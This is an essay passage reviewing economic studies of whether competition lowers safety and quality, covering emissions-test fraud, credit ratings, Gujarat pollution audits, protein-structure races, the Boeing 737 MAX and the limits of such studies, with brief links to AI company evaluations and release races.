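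Both findings can be true. Suppose an industry has 100 dangerous jobs, where 10% of workers get hurt each year, and 100 safer ones, where 2% do. Its overall injury rate is 6%. Imports then eliminate 60 of the dangerous jobs, and employers cut safety spending on the other 40, where the injury rate rises to 12%. The overall rate falls to about 4.9%, although nobody's job has become safer. The two studies also made different comparisons. McManus and Schaur looked at what happened as imports grew, which is closer to the question of how firms respond to new competition.

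### Which faults cost the firm money?

Hausman's explanation, unlike Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation, doesn't depend on customers knowing anything about safety. People who buy electricity usually can't tell which reactor produced it, so a plant's reputation with them hardly matters. But when a malfunction shuts down a reactor, the owner loses money the same day.

Many faults in the other industries do not interrupt a firm's income. A tired truck driver keeps delivering freight, and a factory without machine guards keeps producing goods, perhaps faster. Trains could run over the cracked rail at Hatfield until it broke, but replacing it would have meant closing the line. The prospect of lost income encourages firms to prevent faults that would stop production, but it also discourages them from stopping production to fix other faults.

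Nuclear plants have the same problem with some of their equipment. A reactor can generate electricity with a broken emergency pump, because it needs the pump only in an accident. If the repair requires a shutdown, the owner has a financial reason to wait. Hausman says her explanation relies heavily on a regulator that can shut down unsafe plants. Such a regulator can make a hidden fault as costly to the owner as one that stops the reactor by itself.

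This probably explains part of the difference between industries, but Hausman offers it as a hypothesis, and comparing these industries doesn't really test it. Nuclear plants were highly profitable in the period she studied, while import competition threatened to close some factories, so profits alone might explain why safety held up in nuclear power and worsened in the factories. Trucking and British railways also showed no clear decline in safety, although many of their faults do not stop the firm from earning. Both had more safety enforcement after their reforms, which may have given firms a reason to fix faults that weren't losing them money.

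## What happens when the customer gains and someone else bears the harm?

Reputation protects safety when customers avoid firms they know to be unsafe, but sometimes customers prefer the less safe firm. The owner of a polluting car wants it to pass its emissions test, and the people who breathe the exhaust don't choose the garage that tests it. A company selling bonds wants a high credit rating, but investors who trust an overly generous rating lose money.

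In these markets, Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation works in reverse, because customers punish a firm for being strict. Suppose a garage expects to earn $500 from a customer's future repairs. If it is the only garage in the area, failing his car makes him 2 percentage points less likely to return, an expected loss of $10. With five other garages nearby, he becomes 20 points less likely to return, and the expected loss is $100. If wrongly passing a car carries an expected penalty of $50, the first garage does better by being honest and the second by cheating. Better information could make this worse, since drivers who could compare pass rates would find the lenient garages sooner.

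### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. At the time of the main study, it fixed the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages earn far more from repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate that servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee costs over $2,200 a year, and about half of that would be gross profit. Like an NHS hospital, a garage with a fixed price has to compete on quality, which for most drivers means that their car passes the test.

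Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They measured competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and the average was 1.6. After adjusting for each car's age, mileage, make and model, and for the neighbourhood, they found that each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, this means that about one in 80 of the cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival probably had about three times the average effect.

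Customers seem to leave strict stations. Owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, although some may have scrapped or sold the car.

Stations in busy areas might have higher pass rates for reasons other than competition, such as better-maintained local cars. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 stations run by organizations such as police departments and telephone companies to test only their own vehicles. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates were no higher where more stations were nearby.

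The best evidence of cheating comes from a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer just before the test, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, and a car fails if too many of them are incomplete. Cars from 1996–2000 could pass with up to two incomplete checks, while newer cars were allowed only one, which made the trick harder to use on them. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. A slightly stricter test seems to have removed most of the effect of competition.

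Rivals also had no clear effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations. But the effect of rivals on pass rates was about four times as large at stations less than a year old as at established ones. New stations couldn't attract customers with a low introductory price because the state fixed the fee, and 40% of them closed within a year.

Bennett and colleagues estimate that local competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years, equal to about 2% of failures. They suggest that this added as much pollution as a million extra cars, but they assume every wrongly passed car is among the dirtiest 1% on the road, which seems too pessimistic.

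Competition between neighbouring stations probably explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20–50% of the cars that should have failed, though most of these studies looked at an older kind of test. A station with no rival within two blocks may still cheat, because drivers can go further to find a lenient one. Bennett and colleagues concede that they can't prove competition causes cheating, because stations choose where to open, but the pattern across fleets, car ages and types of owner is hard to explain without competition.

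### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The company selling the bonds usually pays for the rating, while investors use it for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the American market. In the typical industry, another agency, Fitch, issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 but about a third by 2007.

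*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studies how competition from Fitch affected the two older agencies, Moody's and S&P, by comparing industries where Fitch grew at different rates. Where Fitch's share rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded.

S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one version of the analysis, companies with "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with safer "investment-grade" ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

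Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch had grown, so harder-to-predict defaults do not explain why ratings there became less informative. They also used Fitch's 1995 market share to predict its later growth, because events in the 2000s could not have influenced the 1995 share.

One of their explanations is that Fitch's growth reduced the future profits that made a reputation for accuracy worth protecting, when defaults are rare and may come years after a rating. This is plausible, but Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007, so it still had a lot of business to lose. Competition might instead have made it more eager to please the companies that paid for its ratings.

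Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the finding that ratings rose. They found no relationship between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries, and concluded that competition does not inflate ratings. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for differences that stay constant over time, so the disagreement is presumably about differences that changed while Fitch was growing.

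The claim that competition inflated corporate ratings is therefore doubtful. The findings about interest rates and defaults do not depend on that claim, because ratings can become less informative without rising on average. But unobserved changes within industries could have affected those findings too, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Evidence on government credit ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000–2016, finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS seems to have been relatively lenient, so we would expect the older agencies' ratings to have risen if they had been trying to match it.

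Credit ratings may differ from emissions tests because a company usually benefits from a high rating only if investors believe it, and a rating from an agency known for inflating them would do little to persuade investors. A driver whose car passes, by contrast, gets a valid certificate even if everyone knows the garage is corrupt. But some of a rating's value comes from official rules. Many pension funds, for instance, are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, and an inflated rating can satisfy that rule.

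### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. Among other safeguards, an auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

The third-party audits that polluting factories paid for did not work well. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Honest auditors would struggle to compete on price with auditors who made up the numbers instead of measuring.

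With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues tested a different system at 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The other half had four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
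- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Engineers also repeated some measurements at factories under the old system and found that the auditors had often lied. The auditors reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% were over it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

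The table covers all the main pollutants. The last row comes from a separate survey about six months after the final audits.

| Share of pollution readings | Factory chose its auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor reported as within the limit | 83% | 68% |
| Auditor falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Actually within the limit after the experiment | 57% | 60% (could be chance) |

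False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories the researchers had assigned to them, so the new system changed how firms behaved and didn't just select more honest ones.

Actual pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could be due to chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. It fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, though they think those readings were genuine.

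Honest audits reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The dirtiest factories made almost all of the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a factory's power made up over 70% of the regulator's responses to pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of its responses to pollution less than 50% over the limit.

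Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the result. The average fee rose by 21,000 rupees, but taking real measurements cost about 26,000 more than inventing them, so without checks an auditor would still have earned more by lying. Auditors also reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped.

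Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They warn that the effects might fade over time, for instance if the engineers who check the audits started colluding with the auditors.

### Auditors whom firms choose themselves

When customers want leniency that harms other people, competition tends to make products less safe. This can happen even when prices are fixed. Fixed prices, which can encourage hospitals to treat patients better, also encourage garages to pass cars that pollute too much.

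But more competition does not always lead to misconduct. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. For example, an inspector might feel worse about approving faulty brakes than about approving a car with slightly dirty exhaust. Relying on that reaction would be risky where the harm is invisible or the victims are strangers.

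Having fewer auditors might help, because each would have more profit to lose from a scandal and less fear of losing clients. But credit ratings were unreliable at times even when a few agencies dominated the market. According to Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Even a single auditor would have a reason to give a favorable audit to a client that could withhold other work.

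The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors should not compete for the approval of the firms they audit. Someone other than the firm has to choose and pay the auditor, and check some of its work. Random assignment alone may not be enough, since a factory could still bribe the auditor it was given. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market where someone other than the audited firm hired the auditor, so there was little experience of such a system outside their experiment.

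An audit that a firm commissions of its own product is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone independent checks the auditor's work. The same applies when an AI company hires an outside evaluator. A favourable report might mean the product is safe, or that the firm chose an auditor likely to approve it.

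## Does racing to be first lower quality?

Airlines and garages compete mainly on price and service, but some firms compete mainly to finish first. When the first to finish gets most of the reward, every extra week of testing adds to the risk that a rival will finish sooner. Even a firm with a comfortable profit margin then has a reason to stop testing early.

Patents reward the first to file, so inventors are under pressure to be first. Some scholars worry that inventors therefore do less to refine their inventions, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. AI companies may face the same pressure in deciding when to release a model. It is hard to test whether races lower quality, partly because most inventions are too different to compare, but the best evidence comes from biology.

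### Why a scientist might publish too early

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, study biologists who compete to publish a discovery first. In their model, two scientists may be working on the same problem, and neither can see how far the other has got. The longer a scientist works, the better the result, though each extra month adds less than the one before. If she works for a time *m*, she can expect a reward of

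e^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [π × *F* + (1 − π) × *S*].

Here *r* is the rate at which she discounts later rewards, *P* is the project's potential, and *Q*(*m*) is the share of that potential she achieves. Her chance of finishing first is π, and the first and second to finish receive fractions *F* and *S* of the project's value.

Scientists who come second lose some recognition but keep most of it. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), a related study by the same economists, measured the loss. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* reports that second-place projects were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and their papers received 21% fewer citations.

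Suppose another month of work would make a result 1% more valuable, but any rival has a 10% chance of finishing in that month. If the scientist is sure she has a rival, the risk of being beaten lowers her expected reward by about 2% (10% of the 21% she would lose by finishing second). That is more than the month's work would add, so she publishes now. If she thinks there is only a 30% chance that she has a rival, the risk lowers her expected reward by about 0.6%, so she keeps working. She will also stop sooner if the gap between first and second prize is larger, or if rivals tend to start at about the same time.

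A project's potential multiplies the whole reward, so it does not directly change how long a scientist should work on it. But a project with more potential attracts more rivals, and they make her hurry. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their worst work on the most important problems. A larger prize can make everyone in a race less careful, whereas in Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation a larger profit makes a firm more careful.

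### Measuring the quality of a protein structure

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and most journals require them to deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. They usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and adjust a model of the protein's atoms until it fits the pattern that the X-rays make. Because every project has the same goal, Hill and Stein could compare their quality using three measures:

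- resolution, the finest detail visible in the X-ray data, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre)
- how well the model fits the roughly 10% of the data that the scientist set aside for checking
- the share of the protein's building blocks that the model places at implausible angles

The database calculates or checks all three, so scientists cannot exaggerate them. Hill and Stein combined them into one index for 20,434 proteins, using only the first structure released for each.

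The researchers estimated each project's potential from what a scientist would have known before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed the protein. From more than 4,000 such characteristics, they used a statistical method to select the most useful for predicting how often other scientists would cite the resulting paper in its first three years. The predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in citation rankings, so this is a rough measure.

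They counted two teams as racing if the second deposited its own version of a protein before the first team's became public. This measure misses teams that gave up before depositing.

### Were important proteins rushed, or just harder?

Teams raced to determine the structures of about 6% of proteins at the 10th percentile of potential and about 10% of those at the 90th. Low-potential proteins typically took 1.8 years from X-ray to deposit, and high-potential ones took about two and a half months less. The high-potential structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a typical high-potential structure was worse than roughly three-quarters of the low-potential ones.

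Hill and Stein found that quality was lower on important projects even when they compared projects led by the same scientist, which suggests the gap doesn't arise simply because careless scientists prefer fashionable projects. In that comparison, however, the difference in speed could be due to chance. The results also hold within individual journals, so they don't depend on some journals having lower standards.

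A more serious possibility is that important proteins are harder to solve. Larger proteins did have worse structures, but adjusting for size reduced the estimated effect of potential by only about 10%. Size may not capture everything that makes a protein difficult, so Hill and Stein also compared ordinary labs with structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded and try to solve a wide variety of proteins for other researchers to use. These groups publish about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% at other labs, so they have much less reason to race. If important proteins had worse structures only because they were harder to solve, quality should fall by about as much in both kinds of lab.

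The two kinds of lab did work of similar quality on the least important proteins, but between the 10th and 90th percentiles of potential, quality fell by 0.4 standard deviations more at the ordinary labs than at the genomics groups. The ordinary labs also hurried on important proteins, while the genomics groups took slightly longer over them. Quality fell somewhat at the genomics groups too, either because important proteins are harder or because these groups also care a little about being first. Hill and Stein therefore consider 0.4 a conservative estimate.

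This is the strongest evidence in the study. The evidence on time is weaker. The genomics groups finished over a year sooner on average, partly because they seldom had a paper to write, and their work was no worse. The time from X-ray to deposit also leaves out the months scientists spend growing a better crystal, so it is a poor measure of how careful a lab was.

The evidence from recorded races is less clear. Structures in a recorded race took about five months less, but their quality was not measurably lower. Hill and Stein reply that a recorded race is a poor guide to how much competition the scientists expected. So they also compared human proteins with those of other species, because human proteins attract more competition for their medical uses. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and their structures took about two months less and were 0.2 standard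 deviations lower in quality. That is a large difference for so few extra races, so either scientists fear far more races than the database records, or human proteins differ in some other way.

Finally, Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked some to imagine a project that almost certainly had no rival, and others one that almost certainly did. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those without. They planned only slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six checks. In a larger survey of other fields, competition also reduced planned checks in nearly every one. Only about a tenth of the scientists contacted replied, and some may not have wanted to admit that they would skip checks. Still, the experiment varied competition at random, so differences in project difficulty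 cannot explain its results.

### What the rushed work cost

A rough structure may be enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein requires more detail. One proposed standard is a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better, which about 35% of the ordinary labs' structures do not meet.

Other scientists eventually closed about three-quarters of the quality gap by solving the same proteins again. However, the first improvement took an average of 3.1 years and usually required a new crystal and a new experiment. In Hill and Stein's example, a protein takes a year to solve well or six months to solve badly. If one lab rushes and another then solves it well, the two labs spend a year and a half on work that should have taken a year.

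Hill and Stein estimate that this duplication has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, based on 19,000 to 55,000 repeated structures at $80,000 to $160,000 each. The upper figure is probably too high, because it counts every repeat, and fewer than half improved on the original. Some labs would also have redone old structures as equipment got better, even if no one had rushed. Racing also has benefits that Hill and Stein did not measure, such as encouraging effort, so they do not conclude that science has too much competition.

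Structural biologists once had an informal custom to limit the damage from racing. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually let it finish. Teams still competed to grow the crystals, where luck matters and several attempts make success more likely, but the winner could then build its model of the protein without rushing. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Some journals now try to reduce the pressure to be first by promising to treat a paper that comes second the same as one that comes first.

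### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike a bad protein structure, which another lab can redo, a badly designed aircraft may kill people before anyone finds the fault. In 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its short-haul jet. Boeing responded in August 2011 with the 737 MAX. *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing* (Divakaruni and Navarro, 2025) reports that Boeing expected the MAX to cost 10–15% as much to develop as an entirely new aircraft, which would have cost $10–12 billion. By the end of 2017 airlines had ordered almost 4,400 MAX jets.

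Boeing saved this money by updating the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The new engines had to sit further forward and higher, which made the aircraft less stable in some situations. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the wing's angle to the oncoming air, so one faulty reading could activate it at the wrong moment. Boeing wanted to minimize pilot training, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' handbook.

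The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing another 157. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash and grounded it three days after the second, later than most other countries. It lifted the ban in November 2020.

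### Did the race with Airbus cause the crashes?

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports the findings of an 18-month investigation based on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The committee blamed the MAX accidents on faulty technical assumptions, production pressures, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* adds that the committee relied on whistleblowers for its finding that Boeing had accelerated the MAX's development. The committee said that everyone working on the aircraft could see the pressure to stay on schedule, and that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots.

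The FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers, so Boeing employees checked parts of the MAX on the government's behalf. Like the auditors in Gujarat, they were judging the company that paid them. Divakaruni and Navarro say the FAA's safety analysis of MCAS also relied heavily on Boeing's test flights, which did not reveal the danger of using a single sensor. The committee attributed the weak oversight to "regulatory capture", meaning the FAA had become too close to the company it was supposed to supervise.

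Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee did not dispute this, but concluded that any rules that allowed such an aircraft to fly must be badly flawed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly notes that Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". But even if the certification did follow the rules, safety regulation failed to catch the fault.

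The MAX only partly fits Hill and Stein's model. The scientists in the model don't know whether a rival is ahead, while Boeing knew that Airbus was. Boeing also had reasons to keep costs down that had nothing to do with speed. Reusing an old design made the MAX cheaper to develop, and limiting pilot training made it cheaper for airlines to introduce. Investigators cannot easily separate the effects of time pressure from those of cost pressure.

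We also can't tell from one case how often races lead to disasters. Congress investigated the MAX because it crashed, and nobody holds an inquiry into an aircraft that was developed just as quickly but flew safely. Airbus was in the same contest, and the A320neo has had no comparable pair of crashes. We also don't know what Boeing would have built without a rival, since a monopolist might have saved money on a second sensor too. The committee's findings are good evidence that schedule pressure existed and that Boeing hid information, but weaker evidence that competition from Airbus was the reason.

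### What the crashes cost Boeing

Divakaruni and Navarro cite a 2020 estimate that Boeing's fines, compensation and legal fees came to $21 billion, and that its indirect losses from 1,200 cancelled orders came to as much as $60 billion. The second figure works out at $50 million per aircraft, which is probably closer to the selling price than to the profit, so the loss to shareholders was probably smaller. The estimate also dates from the year the grounding ended, so it leaves out later settlements and new orders. Passengers also paid more. Southwest, which operated two-thirds of MAX flights in the United States, raised fares by an average of about $4 on the routes where it had used the aircraft.

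Even the direct costs come to more than $10 billion per crash, hundreds of times what an airline's shareholders typically lose. A penalty that large should make a manufacturer very careful, but only if its managers recognise the danger. Suppose a year's delay would have prevented both crashes but lost Boeing $1 billion of profit on orders that went to Airbus. Counting only the $21 billion of direct costs, the delay would have looked worthwhile to managers who thought the chance of the crashes was more than about 5%. If they thought it was 1%, hurrying would have looked more profitable. A rushed company is also more likely to underestimate the risk, because it has less time to find out what could go wrong.

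## Why are these studies hard to interpret?

Studies of whole industries cover many more cases than the 737 MAX alone, but they still include few disasters, and they share several other weaknesses.

### Too few crashes

Rose's study of airline profits covers 726 carrier-years (one carrier-year is one airline in one year). Rose reports an average of 0.165 fatal accidents per carrier-year, or about 120 in all. Suppose we split the data into two periods with equal numbers of flights and about 60 fatal accidents each. How large a change in safety could we detect?

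If there were 60 fatal accidents in one period, a fall of less than a third or a rise of less than 40% in the next could be luck. The difference between two counts of rare events has a standard deviation of roughly the square root of their sum, and by convention researchers put a difference down to chance unless it is at least about two standard deviations. A fall from 60 to 40 just meets that test, because the difference is 20 and the standard deviation is √(60 + 40) = 10. A rise would have to reach 84, where the difference is 24 and the standard deviation is √(60 + 84) = 12.

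Even those figures are optimistic. If the true risk fell by exactly a third, the second count would still be above 40 about half the time, and researchers would report no significant change. The risk would have to fall by about 45% for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If a reform made fatal accidents 5% more likely, detecting the increase this way would take more than 3,000 fatal accidents in each period. At the sample's rate of four a year, each period would have to last almost 800 years.

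So when a study of fatal crashes finds "no significant effect", competition may still have had a moderate effect. Individual airlines' records are even less informative. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* shows eight major American airlines ranked by passengers' risk of death in each of three overlapping decades. A different airline came first each time, and each of those three was in the bottom half in the other two decades.

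### Counting something more common

Because disasters are rare, researchers can count milder events as well. Rose's data contain about 980 accidents of all kinds. If these were split evenly between two periods, a comparison could detect a fall as small as about 12%. She also compares airlines' more and less profitable years, which uses the data better than comparing two periods.

Using milder events to study disasters works only if both have the same causes. Rose thinks that fatal and non-fatal accidents probably have the same causes and differ mainly in how they happen to end. But the FAA study describes an analysis by Arnold Barnett of major American airlines from 1990 to early 1996, in which airlines with more non-fatal events had a slightly lower risk of death. Serious accidents were the worst guide to that risk, even though they look most like disasters, with a correlation of −0.34 compared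 with −0.10 for incidents.

The FAA study warns against taking this result literally, and with so few airlines and fatal crashes, it may be due to chance. Still, it is a reason to be careful with Rose's clearest results, which come from data on incidents. The dispute over heart-attack mortality arose in the same way. Researchers chose a death rate they could measure well, and critics doubted that it reflected the rest of a hospital's care.

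### Good firms can make a market look uncompetitive

Competition is also difficult to measure, because a high HHI may only mean that customers have chosen the best firm.

Suppose a town has four hospitals that each treat a quarter of the patients, so the HHI is 2,500. One improves its care and attracts patients until it has 40% of the market, leaving the others with 20% each. The HHI rises to 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. Anyone comparing this town with others would see better care where competition seems weaker, even though the hospital improved and grew because patients could choose it.

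Chandra, Finkelstein and colleagues (2016), in *Health Care Exceptionalism?*, found that American hospitals with better survival rates treated more Medicare patients and grew faster. The link was stronger among patients transferred from another hospital than among those who came through the emergency room, which suggests that it arose partly because people chose better hospitals. Hospitals with more patients may also get better through practice.

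Chandra and colleagues estimate that heart-attack survival rose by 3.9 percentage points between 1996 and 2008, and that about a quarter of the rise came from patients moving to better hospitals. A study that tracked only each hospital's own death rate would miss this benefit.

The way researchers match patients to markets can also mislead them. In *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (1999), the working-paper version of their Medicare study, Kessler and McClellan point out that most earlier researchers assigned each patient the market concentration (HHI) of the hospital she attended. If very sick people travel to a famous hospital in a city with many other hospitals, their deaths will look like an effect of competition.

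Kessler and McClellan instead calculate the HHI from patients' predicted choices of hospital, as Gaynor and colleagues later did in England. This solves much of the problem, but Mordoh notes that hospitals also choose which markets to enter and leave. If weak hospitals stay out of towns that already have a strong one, the best hospitals will have few rivals, and competition will look more harmful than it is even if researchers calculate market shares carefully.

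### What else changed at the same time

Governments usually change other things when they introduce competition. A simple comparison of commuter airlines' accidents before and after 1978 would attribute to competition much of the improvement that came from that year's stricter safety rules. Stronger enforcement tends to make competition look harmless, while weaker enforcement, like the FAA's in the early 1980s, can make it look more harmful than it is.

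Technical progress can also hide harm from competition. Suppose an industry's accident rate would have fallen by 7% a year, about the trend in Rose's airline data, but competition slows the fall to 5%. After ten years the accident rate is 40% lower than when competition began, but 24% higher than it would have been without competition.

To detect harm from competition, we would have to know how fast the accident rate would have fallen without it. Savage's two projections for American airlines after 1978 gave different answers depending on the starting year. A comparison group with the same technology and no new competition would help, such as the reactors that some American utilities kept while others sold theirs. But a government that deregulates all of a country's airlines at once leaves no such group.

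### Competition above a legal minimum

Safety regulation was in force throughout most of these studies. Rose points out that commercial considerations alone determine an airline's safety spending only if the airline would choose to do more than the FAA requires.

Most of these studies measure how competition affects safety above a legal minimum. Suppose an airline must spend $10 million a year to meet the rules and chooses to spend $15 million. Competition then makes it want to spend only $6 million, but the rules keep it at $10 million, so a researcher sees a cut of $5 million when the airline wanted to cut $9 million. If the airline had been spending only the required $10 million, the researcher would see no change. The same pressure could do far more damage in an industry without a legal minimum.

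Whether firms meet the minimum standard depends on enforcement. Rose notes that how well an airline complies depends on the cost of complying, the chance of being caught and the penalty. If inspectors rarely visit, a firm under pressure can go below the standard.

The FAA study suggests that extra surveillance of airlines in financial difficulty could also hide a link between profits and accidents. If inspectors prevent the accidents a struggling airline would otherwise have had, its record will look normal. A researcher would find no link and might conclude that financial pressure is harmless, even though accidents would rise if the inspectors left. Rose's estimate of how profits affect accidents therefore applies only to airlines that the FAA supervises.

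The race to publish protein structures is closer than most of these examples to competition without a safety regulator. The quality of the structures fell, but a poor model of a protein doesn't injure anyone by itself.

### Less safe does not mean too unsafe

Even if a study avoided all these problems and showed that competition had made a product less safe, buyers might still be better off, because firms might have been providing more safety than buyers wanted to pay for.

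For example, suppose an extra inspection adds $5 to each ticket and lowers the passenger's risk of death by one in a million. Competition then leads the airline to drop the inspection and cut its fare by $5. Passengers gain if, fully informed, they would have paid only $2 for the lower risk, and lose if they would have paid $10. The number of extra accidents is the same either way, so accident data alone can't show whether the airline was right to drop the inspection.

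It is also unclear how much passengers would pay for safety. Officials usually value 100 deaths in one crash the same as 100 deaths in separate car accidents. The FAA study points out that if people especially dread large crashes, this method could lead to too little spending on air safety.

This defence of lower safety applies only to people who accept the risk in return for a lower price, so it does not cover harm to third parties.

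### The average firm and the worst one

Most studies estimate an average effect, which can hide a few very dangerous firms. Rose points out that most airlines that entered after deregulation had no fatal accidents, while a few had extremely high rates. World Airlines had more than 51 accidents per million departures in 1981–85, and the next highest rate in her sample was 12.5. World had only two accidents, so it may have been unlucky. Still, an average for new airlines describes neither World nor the many new airlines that had no fatal accidents.

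A small dangerous firm has little effect on an industry's overall safety record when accidents harm only the firm's own customers. It matters much more if one failure can harm everyone, as a misaligned AI system might. Suppose nine large firms each have 11% of a market and a small one has 1%. At first, each firm has a 1% annual chance of a disaster. Competition then halves each large firm's risk to 0.5%, but the small firm cuts corners and its risk rises to 10%.

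| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster risk at each of the nine large firms | 1% | 0.5% |
| Disaster risk at the small firm | 1% | 10% |
| Average risk, weighted by market share | 1% | 0.6% |
| Chance of at least one disaster in the industry | 9.6% | 14% |

A study of the typical firm would correctly find that competition had halved the risk, and a study of customers would correctly find that their risk had fallen by about 40%. But if any one disaster harms everyone, competition has increased everyone's risk.

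Studies often have the least information about the firms most likely to have safety problems. Rose's work on profits omits commuter airlines, whose financial data were unreliable, although she suspected that they were quite sensitive to financial pressure.

### When a result applies elsewhere

To use a result from one industry in another, we need to know what caused it. Mordoh says researchers have generally treated hospitals as a "black box". They relate the number of rivals to the number of deaths without investigating what hospitals did differently. Such a result might not hold for hospitals in another country, let alone for a different kind of firm.

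The high accident rate of commuter airlines shows why the cause matters. Stricter rules on training should have helped if these airlines were spending too little on safety, but would have done little if they crashed more often because small propeller aircraft are less reliable and small airports are poorly equipped. Rose notes that commuter airlines in the network of Allegheny, a larger airline, matched the jet airlines' safety record in 1970–80. She thinks their aircraft and routes are unlikely to fully explain this record, which is a reason to expect that better training and maintenance would make other small airlines safer too.

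A result is most likely to hold elsewhere when researchers have shown how competition produced it and we can check whether the same conditions exist there. The study of New York emissions tests does well on both counts, because competition clearly raised pass rates only where drivers wanted a lenient test, were willing to switch garages and had a car on which cheating was easy.

We can look for these conditions in any industry where firms choose their own inspectors by finding out who picks the inspector, what that person wants and how easily the inspector could cheat. Hausman's explanation for the safety of nuclear plants gives us another thing to check: whether a fault stops the firm from earning money. But that explanation is still only a hypothesis, so it is a less reliable guide to other industries.

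The size of an effect is much harder to generalize than its direction. The number of wrongful passes that each extra garage caused in New York depends on the state's fees, the distance between garages and the details of the test, so there is no reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

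## How have AI developers treated safety under competition?

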